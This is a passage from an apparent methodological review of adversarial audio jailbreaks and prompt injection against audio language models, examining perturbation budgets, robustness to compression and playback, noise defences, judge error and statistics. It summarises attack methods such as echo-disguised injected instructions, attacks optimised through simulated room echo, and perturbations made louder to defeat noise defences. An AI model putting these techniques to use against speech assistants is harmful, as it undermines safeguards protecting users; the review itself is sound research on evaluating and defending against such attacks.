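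The tightest frequency limit had very different effects on the two recordings for which the paper gives figures. It did not weaken Mountain, which succeeded on 20 prompts with no stated limit, but it cut Music from 24 prompts to seven, close to the level of random noise. So although there was no general relationship between strictness and success, at least one recording became much less effective under a strict limit.

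To limit duration, Gupta and colleagues left the recording unchanged and optimised a snippet of 2, 1, 0.1 or 0.01 seconds, whose samples could take any value from -1 to 1. The shortest snippet has 160 samples, as many free values as the tightest frequency limit leaves in a two-second recording. They report that the 0.01-second snippet produced the most potent attack of the four.

The argument from nested budgets applies only approximately here. An attacker with two seconds to fill could put silence before a successful 0.01-second snippet, but the model would also process the silence and might respond differently. Still, a search that does worse with 200 times as many samples has probably missed good solutions.

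Another experiment by Gupta and colleagues supports this suspicion. They fitted a one-second snippet to four recordings at once and limited its sample amplitudes to 0.1. Such snippets succeeded on an average of 28.3 per cent of prompts when played before a fifth recording, compared with 15.4 per cent for snippets fitted to a single recording with no amplitude limit. The comparison is loose because the second average covers all four snippet lengths. But a one-second search without the amplitude limit could have returned the same snippets. Training on all five recordings also produced a lower loss than training on any one of them, so using more recordings seems to have helped the search more than the tighter limit hurt it.

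An attack with a duration limit can still be audible. Gupta and colleagues describe the one-second snippet as a passing burst of noise, and a full-amplitude snippet of 0.01 seconds would probably sound like a click. They report no listening test for any of their limits. They state that perturbations at ε = 0.001 or below are inaudible, which is plausible during ordinary speech, where the signal-to-perturbation ratio is about 34 dB or more, but less certain in pauses.

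### Attacks disguised as echo or street noise

An attacker can also let people hear the added sound but make it seem innocent, which is useful when the victim is present. In most jailbreaks the attacker is the user, who has little need to hide anything. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a third party who alters a recording that someone else later plays to a voice assistant. The attacker wants the assistant to follow hidden instructions, such as to send an email, without alerting its user.

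AudioHijack shapes the perturbation to resemble room echo. It learns filters that mimic room acoustics and uses them to spread the perturbation over time and frequency. Average success ranged from 79 to 96 per cent across 13 audio language models and six kinds of misbehaviour, with user requests that were not used to train the attack.

The norm of a perturbation can be a poor guide to what people notice. For example, a single echo with one-third of the amplitude of the original speech has a signal-to-perturbation ratio below 10 dB. If the speech has peaks of 0.5, the echo changes some samples by about 0.17, which is more than Gupta and colleagues' loosest budget allows. Yet a listener would probably hear only that the speaker was in a room. AudioHijack requires the altered recording to sound similar to the original, so its success rates are not evidence about attacks with a small ε.

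Kang, Xu and Li (2024), in *AdvWave*, leave the spoken request intact and append a sound that resembles a car horn, a barking dog or an air conditioner. During the search, they ask an audio language model whether the added sound is, for example, a car horn, and penalise the attack when the answer is no:

total loss = attack loss + λ · disguise loss

The disguise loss constrains the character of the sound, and the weight λ sets how much it counts. On Qwen2-Audio, adding this loss at the chosen weight raised the stealth score and left attack success about the same for several types of noise.

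The stealth score is hard to interpret because it averages a noise ratio, the similarity between spectrograms of the original and altered audio, and a human rating, each on a scale from 0 to 1. AdvWave scored between 0.70 and 0.72 on three models, compared with 1 for unaltered audio. An average of 0.71 could include a human rating as low as 0.13 if both automatic scores were perfect. The combined score therefore only weakly supports Kang and colleagues' conclusion that listeners cannot tell their attacks from natural sounds.

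Chen, Wang and colleagues list both AdvWave and the attack by Peri and colleagues as perceptible because the recordings contain a spoken harmful request. Peri and colleagues' perturbations were more than 60 dB below the speech, but anyone listening would still hear the request.

### Inaudible noise and recognisable words

In WhisperInject, the attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, the spoken words are harmless, but the noise may be louder than the speech. The paper acknowledges that people may notice distortion and claims only that they can still recognise the words.

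Listeners recognised the words in two tests. In the first, six people who knew the expected phrase confirmed that they could make it out in every clip. In the second, a blind test, five others heard 66 clips without knowing what to expect and identified the words correctly all 330 times. However, the clips contained only two phrases, so listeners could have learned them after the first few. The result is good evidence that these two short phrases remain recognisable after the attack, but weaker evidence that longer or less familiar speech would.

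WhisperInject's human tests used attacks at ε = 0.2. For larger budgets, its only evidence on intelligibility is the average STOI score, which fell from 0.696 at 0.2 to 0.591 at 0.5. Schwarzer and colleagues found that a high STOI score can be misleading when an attacker has optimised for it. When they tried to make a denoiser output a chosen phrase, some results scored above 0.5 for that phrase although a listener could hear at most a faint robotic trace of it. WhisperInject does not optimise for STOI, so its scores should be more reliable. They show that the speech became less clear as the budget grew, but not at what budget people would stop understanding it.

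## Compression, playback and added noise

Nearly all the jailbreak results above are for models that receive exactly the samples the attacker computed. In everyday use, software may compress the recording first, or a microphone may pick it up from a loudspeaker across the room. These changes should disrupt a faint perturbation more than a loud one, so a tight limit on perturbation size that doesn't reduce attack success on the original file could reduce it on the altered audio.

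### Re-recording with a phone

Gupta and colleagues altered finished SALMONN jailbreaks in four ways. They silenced short stretches, applied a band-pass filter, ran a denoising algorithm, or played the audio aloud in a quiet place and recorded it with an iPhone 12. (The paper gives the distance to the loudspeaker as "4s", presumably a misprint.) They had not optimised the attacks to withstand these changes. The table gives their percentages as numbers of successful prompts out of 60.

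| Recording and limit | Unaltered | Segments silenced | Band-pass filter | Denoised | Re-recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, ε = 0.001 | 34 | 19 | 31 | 17 | 8 |
| Mountain, no stated limit | 20 | 22 | 30 | 19 | 10 |
| Music, ε = 0.001 | 16 | 8 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Music, no stated limit | 24 | 16 | 26 | 7 | 9 |

Re-recording reverses which of the two Mountain attacks succeeds more often. Success falls from 56.7 to 13.3 per cent at ε = 0.001, and from 33.3 to 16.7 per cent with no stated limit. The new order depends on a difference of two prompts, although it is consistent with the expected penalty for a quiet perturbation. The Music attacks keep their order, but the gap between them shrinks from eight prompts to one.

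For each recording, re-recording cost the initially stronger attack more of its successes. The stronger attack was the tightly limited one for Mountain and the other one for Music. The simplest explanation is that re-recording pushed every attack towards the same low success rate, whatever its limit. After re-recording, the nine attacks in the paper's table, which include frequency-limited attacks and short snippets, drew toxic answers to an average of fewer than eight of the 60 prompts, compared with about five for plain random noise. Gupta and colleagues conclude that many jailbreaks keep a considerable success rate after such changes, which fits the results for filtered audio better than those for re-recorded audio. They give no figures for re-recorded audio without a perturbation, so the attack may not have caused some of the remaining successes.

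The other alterations didn't consistently do more harm to attacks with a tight limit either. Denoising halved the success of Mountain at ε = 0.001 but barely changed that of the version with no stated limit. With Music, it removed 17 of the 24 successes from the version with no stated limit and only four of 16 from the version with a tight limit. Two recordings, each with one attack per limit, are too few to separate the effect of the limit from the peculiarities of a particular search.

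For Mountain with no stated limit, the band-pass filter raised the number of successful prompts from 20 to 30. This is another sign that the search missed better attacks, unless the rise is due to chance or an unstated limit ruled out the filtered audio.

### Random noise as a defence

Peri and colleagues defended their models by adding random noise to each incoming recording. They expected the speech encoder to tolerate the noise, which would drown out any perturbation. With the faintest noise they tried, at a speech-to-noise ratio of 60 dB, attack success on the four models fell from 90.3–93.9 per cent to 2.9–8.1 per cent. With louder noise, at 48, 30 or 24 dB, it never exceeded 4.4 per cent.

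Noise 60 dB below the speech is extremely faint. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, it typically changes a sample by 0.00005, or less than two 16-bit steps. The adversarial perturbations were even fainter, at 62 to 68 dB below the speech on average. The attack's success rate under the defence was not much higher than that of 60 dB noise without an attack, which was 0.3 to 5.0 per cent over three tries.

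The linear model described earlier does not predict such a collapse. It gives a computed perturbation a 45 dB advantage over random noise in a two-second clip, so noise of similar loudness should barely affect the attack. The collapse may have occurred partly because the search stopped at the first harmful answer, which left the perturbation with little margin. The model's answers may also change too irregularly at this scale for a linear approximation to describe them.

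The defence also makes the models less helpful. Peri and colleagues asked three of the models 100 harmless spoken questions, with and without noise. At 60 dB, the number of helpful answers fell from 42 to 35 on a Flan-T5 model, and from 79 to 70 and from 81 to 73 on two Mistral models. They regard this as a minor loss, though the Flan-T5 model gave a sixth fewer helpful answers with noise that few listeners would notice.

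An attacker who knows about the noise can recover much of the lost success with a louder perturbation. Peri and colleagues tested this on one Flan-T5 model with noise at 24 dB:

| Attack | Success | Average signal-to-perturbation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.9% | about 60 dB |
| Noise added, attacker unaware | 2.5% | about 60 dB |
| Noise added, attacker prepared | 68.2% | 10 dB |

The prepared attacker's perturbations had about 100,000 times the energy of the original ones, and about 25 times the energy of the defensive noise. The search was also slower, with about 60 per cent of attacks succeeding after 50 rounds, compared with about 80 per cent on the undefended model. The search stopped at 100 rounds, so an attacker who ran it for longer might do better.

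This result is the best evidence that added noise can make a perturbation limit constrain an attack it would not otherwise affect. On the undefended model, a limit of ε = 0.001 would have changed nothing. The prepared attacker took steps of 0.0001, ten times the usual size, so 100 rounds could move a sample by up to 0.01. Given that maximum, an average speech-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB implies fairly quiet speech, at a level of about 0.03 or less. For speech at 0.03, a limit of 0.001 would keep the ratio at about 30 dB or above, which rules out the typical perturbation in this test.

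The result may still overstate how loud the perturbation must be to survive the noise. Larger steps produce louder perturbations by themselves, and Peri and colleagues did not look for the quietest one that would survive.

### Actual size and permitted size

A perturbation's robustness to noise depends on its actual size, which may be well below the budget ε. If two attacks have budgets of 0.001 and 0.1 but neither perturbation exceeds 0.0002, noise could affect both equally. The budget would then appear to have no influence on robustness if the attacks were compared by ε.

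Cheng, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Never Stop Speaking*, ran into this problem with a denial-of-service attack, which wastes a provider's computing power by making a model talk for as long as possible. They limited the perturbation to ε = 0.0001 and added it only where someone was speaking. On three audio language models, 83 to 87 per cent of the altered recordings pushed the output to its maximum of 1,024 tokens, while unaltered recordings and random noise never did.

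To test the finished attacks, Cheng and colleagues added random noise whose largest value was a multiple α of the limit:

‖η‖∞ = α · ε

where η is the added noise. The attacks tolerated a little noise and then weakened gradually as the noise approached the size of the perturbation. The value of α at which this began differed between models, although they all had the same ε. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the search, which may use different amounts of the allowance on different models.

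Suppose one perturbation reaches the full limit and another only a fifth of it. Noise with α = 0.5 is then half as large as the first and 2.5 times as large as the second. To compare how well attacks resist noise, researchers therefore need the measured size of each perturbation, preferably its energy as well as its peak.

MP3 compression also weakened the denial-of-service attack. Cheng and colleagues suggest that compression distorts the fine detail the perturbation depends on. They add that an attacker could prepare for this by including compression in the search for a perturbation, as Peri and colleagues did with noise.

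### Compression at a large budget

MP3 encoders discard masked sounds, so compression should in principle remove the kind of perturbation that Qin and colleagues designed. It should affect loud perturbations less.

 The results for WhisperInject do not bear this out consistently. Its limit of ε = 0.2 is 200 times the 0.001 at which Gupta and colleagues consider a perturbation inaudible. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports how the finished attacks fared after common kinds of processing. The table gives the number of successful prompts out of 23 for each model:

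| Processing | Phi-4-Multimodal | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 16 | 20 | 18 |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Random noise at 20 dB | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Random noise at 10 dB | 15 | 8 | 6 |

An attack with a large perturbation budget can still fail after compression. MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second reduced the number of successful prompts on the smaller Qwen model from 20 to six (87.0 to 26.1 per cent), while the number on Phi-4 stayed at 16. Uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second takes 256 kilobits per second, so this setting only halves the data.

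How much detail the encoder discards seems to matter little on the Qwen models. Lowering the bit rate from 128 to 32 kilobits per second made the attack fail on just one more prompt for each model, while AAC, a different compression method, reduced attack success far less than MP3 at the same bit rate. Resampling to 8 kHz, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, reduced attack success the most on both models, possibly because the attacks rely on those higher frequencies.

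Neither the stopping rule nor the loss in WhisperInject's search favors perturbations that survive compression. The paper tested compression only at ε = 0.2, so it is unknown whether attacks at 0.3 or 0.5 would have survived it better.

### Playing an attack across a room

Playback adds echo and background noise, and the loudspeaker and microphone also alter the sound. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, simulated echo during the search to prepare their attacks for it. In each round, they passed the attack audio through five randomly chosen room simulations and averaged the loss.

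In these tests, the attacker was either the user, who played an altered harmful request, or a bystander, who waited until the user had finished speaking and then played a separate clip. The bystander aimed to make the model answer with a fixed rude refusal, which is easier than eliciting detailed harmful content. Neither attack had an effective limit on size beyond the range of the audio format.

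The test room measured 10 by 4 metres, with noise from an air conditioner, a ticking clock and outside. A smart speaker played the attacks, and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded them for the model Qwen-Audio. When the search for attacks included simulated echo, 88 per cent of the user's attacks worked at least once in ten tries from two metres. The bystander's attacks had a success rate of 100 per cent from one metre with the two loudspeakers on opposite sides of the phone, and 70 per cent with both on the same side.

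Without simulated echo, the bystander's attacks never worked. A bigger budget could not have helped, because the perturbation size was already unlimited. The same kind of attack succeeded almost every time as a digital file, so the failure came from playback. Larger perturbations may still be necessary, since Qin and colleagues' attacks on the speech recogniser Lingvo needed them to survive simulated echo. An attacker probably needs both a large enough perturbation budget and a search that accounts for echo.

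Chen, Song and colleagues also played Peri and colleagues' attack through the loudspeaker. It did worse than their own attack, even the version that ignored echo. That fits the idea that playback weakens very quiet perturbations more, but the two attacks differ in more than loudness. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* describes 2025 work by Sadasivan and colleagues that also addressed playback, using voice commands embedded in background audio.

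The bystander's attacks still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after MP3 compression, AAC compression or added noise. The success rate of the user's attacks fell, but stayed above 20 per cent when counted over ten tries. The bystander's result is weaker evidence of the perturbation's robustness than it seems, because some of the clips worked without one. In the basic version, the clip contains a spoken instruction to give the rude answer, and speech remains easy to understand after compression.

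Distance also affects how strongly an attack reaches the microphone. Moving a loudspeaker from one metre to three weakens its direct sound by about 9.5 dB, while the background noise stays the same. On eight models, the bystander's success rate fell from 66–84 per cent at one metre to 22–44 per cent at three. On SALMONN, the model that Gupta and colleagues attacked, it fell from 84 to 44 per cent.

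These distance figures may be unreliable, because six of the eight models lost exactly 16 points between one and two metres and exactly 24 between two and three, and separate measurements would rarely match so closely. Distance is also an imperfect proxy for the perturbation budget because it changes the balance between direct sound and echo. None of these five studies tested the budget directly by repeating the search at several values of ε with the noise or echo included each time.

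## How attack success is measured and how certain the numbers are

Even for the same attack audio, every success rate in the jailbreak sweeps depends on the decoding method, the judge, how harmful an answer must be to count as a success, and which attempts researchers include. Changing the judge alone can move a success rate by almost 40 percentage points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest success rates across budgets in the WhisperInject sweep.

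### From one answer to a percentage

Take the 87.0 per cent that *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* reports for WhisperInject at ε = 0.2. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B receives the altered question about the weather and writes an answer. GPT-4o then grades the answer under the StrongREJECT scheme. It sets r to 0 for a refusal and 1 for anything else, and rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

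score = r · (s + c) / 2

GPT-4o grades each answer three times, and an answer counts as a success if its average score is at least 0.25. Twenty of the 23 answers met this threshold.

This threshold is lenient, because an answer that doesn't refuse passes even if it is only halfway up the scale for specificity and at the bottom for convincingness. The 87.0 per cent is therefore the share of requests that got at least some help, which may be well above the share that got a full answer. A stricter threshold could also change how the budgets compare, since two budgets with the same share of answers above 0.25 can have different shares above 0.75.

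Success rates depend as much on the denominator as on the threshold. Peri and colleagues count only recordings that the model handled safely before the attack. Of 360 recordings, 302 qualify for one of their Mistral models but only 158 for SpeechGPT, so the two models' success rates refer to different sets of questions. Gupta and colleagues screened their prompts in advance and kept those that SALMONN refused.

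*ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success as a share of all requests. Its attack has no perturbation and no ε. It pairs a typed question that looks harmless with synthetic speech or sound that supplies the harmful context, and a language model revises the pair after each failure. An attack succeeds only if the typed question passes a safety check, the target model recognises the audio, and its answer is unsafe and based on the audio. For comparison, the paper also tests a fixed set of prompts called JALMBench on the model Audio Flamingo 3. Only 25.3 per cent of the JALMBench typed questions passed the safety check, and 12.6 per cent of all requests succeeded. Dividing by only the questions that passed would have given a success rate of about 50 per cent.

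### What each judge counts as success

The judges in these studies answer different questions:

| Study | Judge | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Mixtral 8x7B | Any of six problems, from hateful language to political opinion |
| Peri and colleagues | Claude 2.1 | The answer is unsafe and also relevant to the question |
| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | StrongREJECT, using GPT-4o | Average score of at least 0.25 |
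| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | LlamaGuard | The classifier labels the answer unsafe |
| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | JailbreakEval, using a text classifier | The classifier labels the answer harmful |
| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | Three people per answer | Average rating of at least 3 out of 5 |
| He and colleagues | LlamaGuard | The answer is unsafe and based on audio that the model recognised |

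Gupta and colleagues used the judge with the broadest definition. Its instructions cover toxic language, bias, dangerous guidance, misinformation, personal information and political opinion, so an answer that only gets a fact wrong can count as toxic. Its only other label is "Refused", so it also labels harmless answers as refusals.

Peri and colleagues added the relevance requirement because speech models often mishear. In one of their examples, a question about laundering money drew an answer about lending it. They also filtered out gibberish during the attack. On the same set of answers, Peri and colleagues' definition would probably give a lower success rate than the one Gupta and colleagues used. Yet Peri and colleagues report success above 90 per cent, while Gupta and colleagues report an average of 17.7 per cent under their ε limits. The difference between judges therefore cannot explain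 this gap and, if anything, makes it look smaller.

Gupta and colleagues also scored answers with Detoxify, which rates how toxic a text is. Toxicity and success rate don't always rank attacks in the same order. A one-second snippet played before the Music recording succeeded on 25.0 per cent of prompts, with an average toxicity of 0.088. A similar snippet before the Excitement recording succeeded on only 20.0 per cent, but its answers were more toxic, averaging 0.136. During optimisation, average toxicity rose sharply while the success rate rose only modestly. Testing a range of perturbation budgets could likewise show a trend in toxicity but none in success rate.

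In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, people rated 69 answers, 23 from each of three models, and judged 54 harmful. On the same attacks, StrongREJECT also counted 54, JailbreakEval 55 and LlamaGuard 62. The matching totals are reassuring, but they don't show that people and StrongREJECT picked the same 54 answers. The human standard was also lenient, since it counted a rating of 3 as harmful, which means potentially dangerous but not specific.

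The judges' scores differ much more on the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench. For Phi-4-Multimodal, the success rate was 34 per cent under StrongREJECT and 73 per cent under both of the other automatic judges. Phi-4 ties for the most resistant of the five models tested when StrongREJECT is the judge, but is the most vulnerable under JailbreakEval.

An older method searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and treats their absence as success. In *SARSteer*, a study of defences, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) used phrase matching to count refusals and a language model to count successful attacks. When they gave undefended Qwen2-Audio a spoken version of FigStep, a collection of harmful requests, phrase matching counted 62.0 per cent of answers as refusals and the language model counted 51.6 per cent as successes. These add up to 113.6 per cent, so if both figures describe the same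 answers, at least 13.6 per cent were counted as both. Peri and colleagues describe answers that could be counted as both because they open with a refusal and then provide the harmful content.

### How often the judge is wrong

Chen and colleagues measured the errors of their judge, GPT-4o-mini. One of the researchers labelled 120 answers to attacked recordings without knowing which condition each came from, and found 21 harmless and 99 harmful. No second person checked the labels. The judge wrongly flagged two of the 21 harmless answers as harmful (9.5 per cent) and missed 13 of the 99 harmful ones (13.1 per cent). With so few answers, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 3 to 29 per cent for false alarms and 8 to 21 per cent for misses.

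If f is the share of harmless answers that the judge flags and m the share of harmful answers that it misses, then

measured rate = f + (1 − f − m) · true rate

The measured rate of 76.7 per cent implies a true rate of (0.767 − 0.095) / 0.774, or about 87 per cent. Allowing for uncertainty in f and m, Chen and colleagues estimate the true rate at roughly 83 to 95 per cent.

The formula also implies that if the judge's error rates are the same at every budget, the measured difference in success rate between two budgets is the true difference multiplied by 1 − f − m, here 0.774. A true difference of 20 points would appear as about 15, so judge error would make a trend across budgets look flatter without reversing it.

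But error rates may well differ between budgets. When Chen and colleagues removed one frequency band from their perturbations, measured success fell to 5 per cent. False alarms alone should have produced 9.5 per cent, so the formula gives a negative true success rate. Evidently, either the judge made fewer false alarms on these answers or the false-alarm rate estimated from 21 answers was too high. A louder perturbation might also produce more garbled or half-relevant answers, which are harder to judge. None of the sweeps with an automatic judge reports its error rate separately for each budget.

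On 50 prompts, GPT-4o-mini counted 38 successes (76 per cent), while a second, newer judge, GPT-5.6-sol, counted 32 (64 per cent). They agreed on 40 answers. Of the other ten, GPT-4o-mini alone flagged eight and GPT-5.6-sol alone flagged two. The human labels suggest that GPT-4o-mini misses harmful answers, yet the newer model found even fewer. The true success rate depends on which definition of harm is used.

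Peri and colleagues also checked their judge against 100 answers that four of the researchers had labelled. They report an F1 score above 80 per cent. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are harmful with the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. They tried several sets of instructions for the judge and kept the one that scored highest on those 100 answers, so the judge would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

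### Decoding settings and repeated tries

When a language model samples its next token instead of always picking the most likely one, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

He and colleagues replayed fixed attacks at different temperatures. On Audio Flamingo 3, success fell from 86 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 to the low or middle 70s between 0.7 and 1.2. On another model, MiMo-Audio, it dropped to 10 per cent at 1.5. At high temperatures the models more often refused the request or described the sound instead of following it. Changing top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens, made less difference.

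Random decoding also lowered attack success in Chen and colleagues' tests on Qwen2-Audio, from 77 per cent to an average of 67 per cent. Their three runs differed by up to 19 points, so if two budgets were each tested once with random decoding, their success rates could differ by 10 or 15 points for reasons unrelated to ε.

The number of tries can matter even more. For attacks using environmental sounds, He and colleagues generated up to 16 clips from the same description and counted a success if any of them worked:

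| Model | One clip | Sixteen clips |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 70% | 95% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 59% | 96% |
| MiMo-Audio | 49% | 85% |

All 16 clips failed on 15 per cent of requests to MiMo-Audio. This would almost never happen if each clip had an independent 49 per cent chance of success, so some requests fail with nearly every clip. No simple formula can therefore convert a best-of-16 success rate into a single-try rate. Revising the attack after each failure also raised success, from 23–30 per cent on the first attempt to 68–88 per cent when the attacker could revise up to 30 times.

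Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 9.5 per cent of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it would flag at least one of 16 harmless answers to the same request about 80 per cent of the time. Peri and colleagues' attack stops at the first flagged answer, so a false flag could end it in any of up to 100 rounds.

He et al. reduce this risk by using one judge to guide the search and another, LlamaGuard, to score the final attempt once. WhisperInject also separates these roles, using GPT-4o-mini to decide when to stop and other judges to score the result. But one of these judges, StrongREJECT, relies on the closely related GPT-4o, which may make some of the same errors as GPT-4o-mini.

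### Two significance checks

The drop from 87.0 to 65.2 per cent in the WhisperInject sweep is a drop from 20 successes out of 23 to 15 out of 23. The 95 per cent intervals, which give the range of true rates reasonably compatible with each result, run from about 68 to 95 per cent and from 45 to 81 per cent. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the 35 successes were spread at random over the 46 answers. This two-sided p-value is 0.17, and researchers usually want it below 0.05 before they call a difference significant. For LlamaGuard's 21 and 19 successes, it is about 0.67.

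Fisher's test treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, although both budgets used the same 23 prompts. A paired test, which looks only at prompts whose outcome changed, would be better. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* gives only the totals, but these are enough to set bounds:

- If five prompts went from success to failure and none went the other way, the exact paired test gives p = 0.06.
- If eight went from success to failure and three the other way, the most that the totals allow, it gives p = 0.23.

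So the dip would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, even in the most favourable case. But 23 prompts are too few to rule out a large effect of the budget. The researchers chose that number to estimate a single success rate to within 15 percentage points at 85 per cent confidence. At the more usual 95 per cent, the margin is about 20 points, and it is wider for a difference between two separate samples.

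The second check uses the Mountain recording in Gupta and colleagues, where the attack succeeded on 34 of 60 prompts at ε = 0.001 and on 20 of 60 with no stated limit. Fisher's test gives p = 0.017 for this difference. A paired test could give a p-value anywhere between 0.0001 and 0.08, depending on which prompts changed outcome. Luck in the choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

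But the test compares the two budgets using only one recording from each, and each recording came from a single search. Each round of the search used only eight of the 66 target sentences. A second search at the same budget might have used them in a different order and ended with a better or worse perturbation. Testing more prompts would not show how much of the 14-prompt difference came from this variation between searches.

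The pair is also one of many possible comparisons. Gupta and colleagues ran 178 experiments, and we would expect a striking difference between two of them even if the budget had no effect. The standard correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, and three comparisons would be enough to raise it to 0.05.

### Random noise and unaltered audio as controls

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model gives harmful answers anyway. In Gupta and colleagues, random noise succeeds on 8 per cent of the 60 prompts, or about five, while attacks under an ε limit succeed on about 11 on average. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for this difference, so a single typical attack is hard to tell from noise on a test set of this size. An attack would need about 15 successes to be clearly distinguishable.

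Noise can appear to succeed because it disturbs the model enough to weaken its refusals, because the model answers some prompts on a second try that it declined during screening, or because the judge mislabels harmless answers as harmful. At the 9.5 per cent false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues estimated, a judge would report success on about that share of prompts even if every answer were harmless.

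The noise in that experiment replaced the recording, so the experiment does not show what would happen if noise of size ε were added to Mountain or Music. A budget sweep needs that comparison. Peri and colleagues came closer to this by adding noise to the spoken questions, 30 or 60 dB below the speech. On their own models, the success rate of computed perturbations was about 90 points higher than that of the added noise, a gap far too wide to be explained by noise or by the judge.

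The same control gave a very different result on SpeechGPT. Peri and colleagues tested perturbations computed on two of their own models, and these succeeded on 6.3 and 10.4 per cent of recordings. Random noise succeeded on 20.3 per cent at 30 dB and 22.2 per cent at 60 dB. The comparison favours noise, which had three tries per recording. If the tries were independent, the noise figures would mean about 7 or 8 per cent per try, roughly the same as the transferred perturbations. Tries on the same recording probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the noise rate per try somewhat higher. In either case, the results don't show that the computed perturbations did better than noise on this model.

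Unaltered recordings are an equally important control, and their success rate depends heavily on the prompts. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio spoken requests from three collections of harmful requests, with no perturbation and no defence. The success rate was 51.6 per cent on FigStep, 27.5 per cent on SORRY-Bench and 2.9 per cent on AdvBench. A 50 per cent success rate for perturbed recordings would therefore be strong evidence of a working attack on AdvBench, but no evidence of one on FigStep, where unaltered recordings succeed about as often.

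The choice of model also affects how well an attack's effect can be measured. Chen and colleagues also attacked LLaMA-Omni, where success rose from 41 per cent on unaltered AdvBench recordings to 61 per cent after the attack. They judged this gap too small to measure which frequencies mattered, and a budget sweep on that model would have the same problem.

### What a sound budget sweep needs

Researchers need to run several searches at each ε, from different random starting points, to separate the effect of the budget from luck in the search. Chen and colleagues repeated their search from three starting points on 20 prompts. They found that the perturbations spread their energy over the frequency bands in nearly the same way each time, with an average rank correlation of 0.97, but they do not report whether the success rates agreed as closely.

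The search also needs tuning at each ε. Gupta and colleagues chose the number of rounds for each recording and used it at all their limits. A setting that works well without a limit may work poorly at ε = 0.0001, and the sweep would then partly measure how well the setting suits each limit. Tuning should use different prompts from the final test, since picking the best of several settings on the test prompts inflates the result.

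For each finished perturbation, researchers should report the largest change to any sample and the perturbation's energy relative to the recording's. Without these figures, readers cannot tell whether the attack used the larger budgets. The researchers should then save the audio in the format an attacker would use, reload the model and measure success on the saved files. Without this step, Chen and colleagues would have missed the losses they found on rerunning at ε = 0.005 and 0.02.

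At every budget, the same prompts should be tested with the unaltered recording, the recording with random noise of matching size, and the recording with the computed perturbation, using the same decoding settings and number of tries for all three. A judge that was not used to find the perturbation should score the answers, and people should check a sample from each budget. Saving the answers also helps, because companies update the models that serve as judges, and later scores may not match the original ones.

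The number of prompts should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that matters. A comparison of two separate groups needs about 290 prompts in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in attack success from 80 to 70 per cent. Using the same prompts at both budgets usually reduces this number. The computing time required helps explain why published sweeps are so much smaller. WhisperInject takes 10 to 15 minutes per prompt on a high-end graphics processor, so 290 prompts at four budgets, with three searches each, would take roughly 600 to 900 hours.

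Each success rate should come with an interval that reflects variation between searches as well as between prompts. One way to compute the interval is to resample both searches and prompts many times and measure how much the success rate varies. Choosing a single test for a trend across all budgets before seeing the results avoids the temptation to pick out the two budgets with the most striking difference.

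## Why a tighter budget may not lower attack success

A tighter limit often leaves jailbreak success unchanged, and published experiments narrow down the possible reasons. There are six plausible explanations: the limit never constrains the attack, success has already levelled off, the search works better at some budgets than at others, large perturbations overshoot, success depends more on the recording than on the budget, or the pattern is due to chance. Several could be true at once, and the explanations may differ between studies.

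### A limit the attack never reaches

If no sample ever reaches ε, raising ε changes nothing. For attacks that clip the perturbation after each step, two runs with the same random seed and different values of ε should therefore produce exactly the same perturbation, as long as no sample reaches either limit.

Peri and colleagues set no limit on the perturbation, but 100 steps of 0.00001 cannot move a sample by more than 0.001. This implicit limit assumes audio scaled from -1 to 1, and the reported signal-to-perturbation ratios, which average 62 to 68 dB, support that assumption. On that scale, speech at the level used in earlier examples (0.05) would have a ratio of about 74 dB after a single step, so the reported averages correspond to a typical change of two to four steps. On the 16-bit integer scale, the same speech would have a root-mean-square value of about 1,640, and even 100 steps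 in the same direction would leave a ratio of 124 dB. The paper's individual examples range from 55 to 73 dB, so the quietest perturbation may have needed only one step.

The typical change was therefore at most one twenty-fifth of the hidden limit. That limit may have mattered only when the attacker needed larger steps to overcome added noise.

Multiplying the step size by the number of rounds gives a quick check on whether a stated limit could bind:

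| Attack | Change to a sample per round | Maximum rounds | Can it reach the stated limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peri and colleagues | 0.00001 | 100 | No stated limit; hidden limit of 0.001 |
| Chen and colleagues, ε = 0.01 | About 0.001 | 3,000 | Yes, in about 10 rounds |
| WhisperInject, ε = 0.2 | About 0.02 to 0.06 in the first round | 1,000 | Almost, within a few dozen rounds |
| Gupta and colleagues | Depends on the gradient | 100 to 1,000 | Unknown |

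Gupta and colleagues moved each sample in proportion to its gradient and did not report a step size, so this check does not work for their sweep. They did log what Whisper transcribed as the search went on, and these transcripts provide indirect evidence because SALMONN takes its speech features from Whisper.

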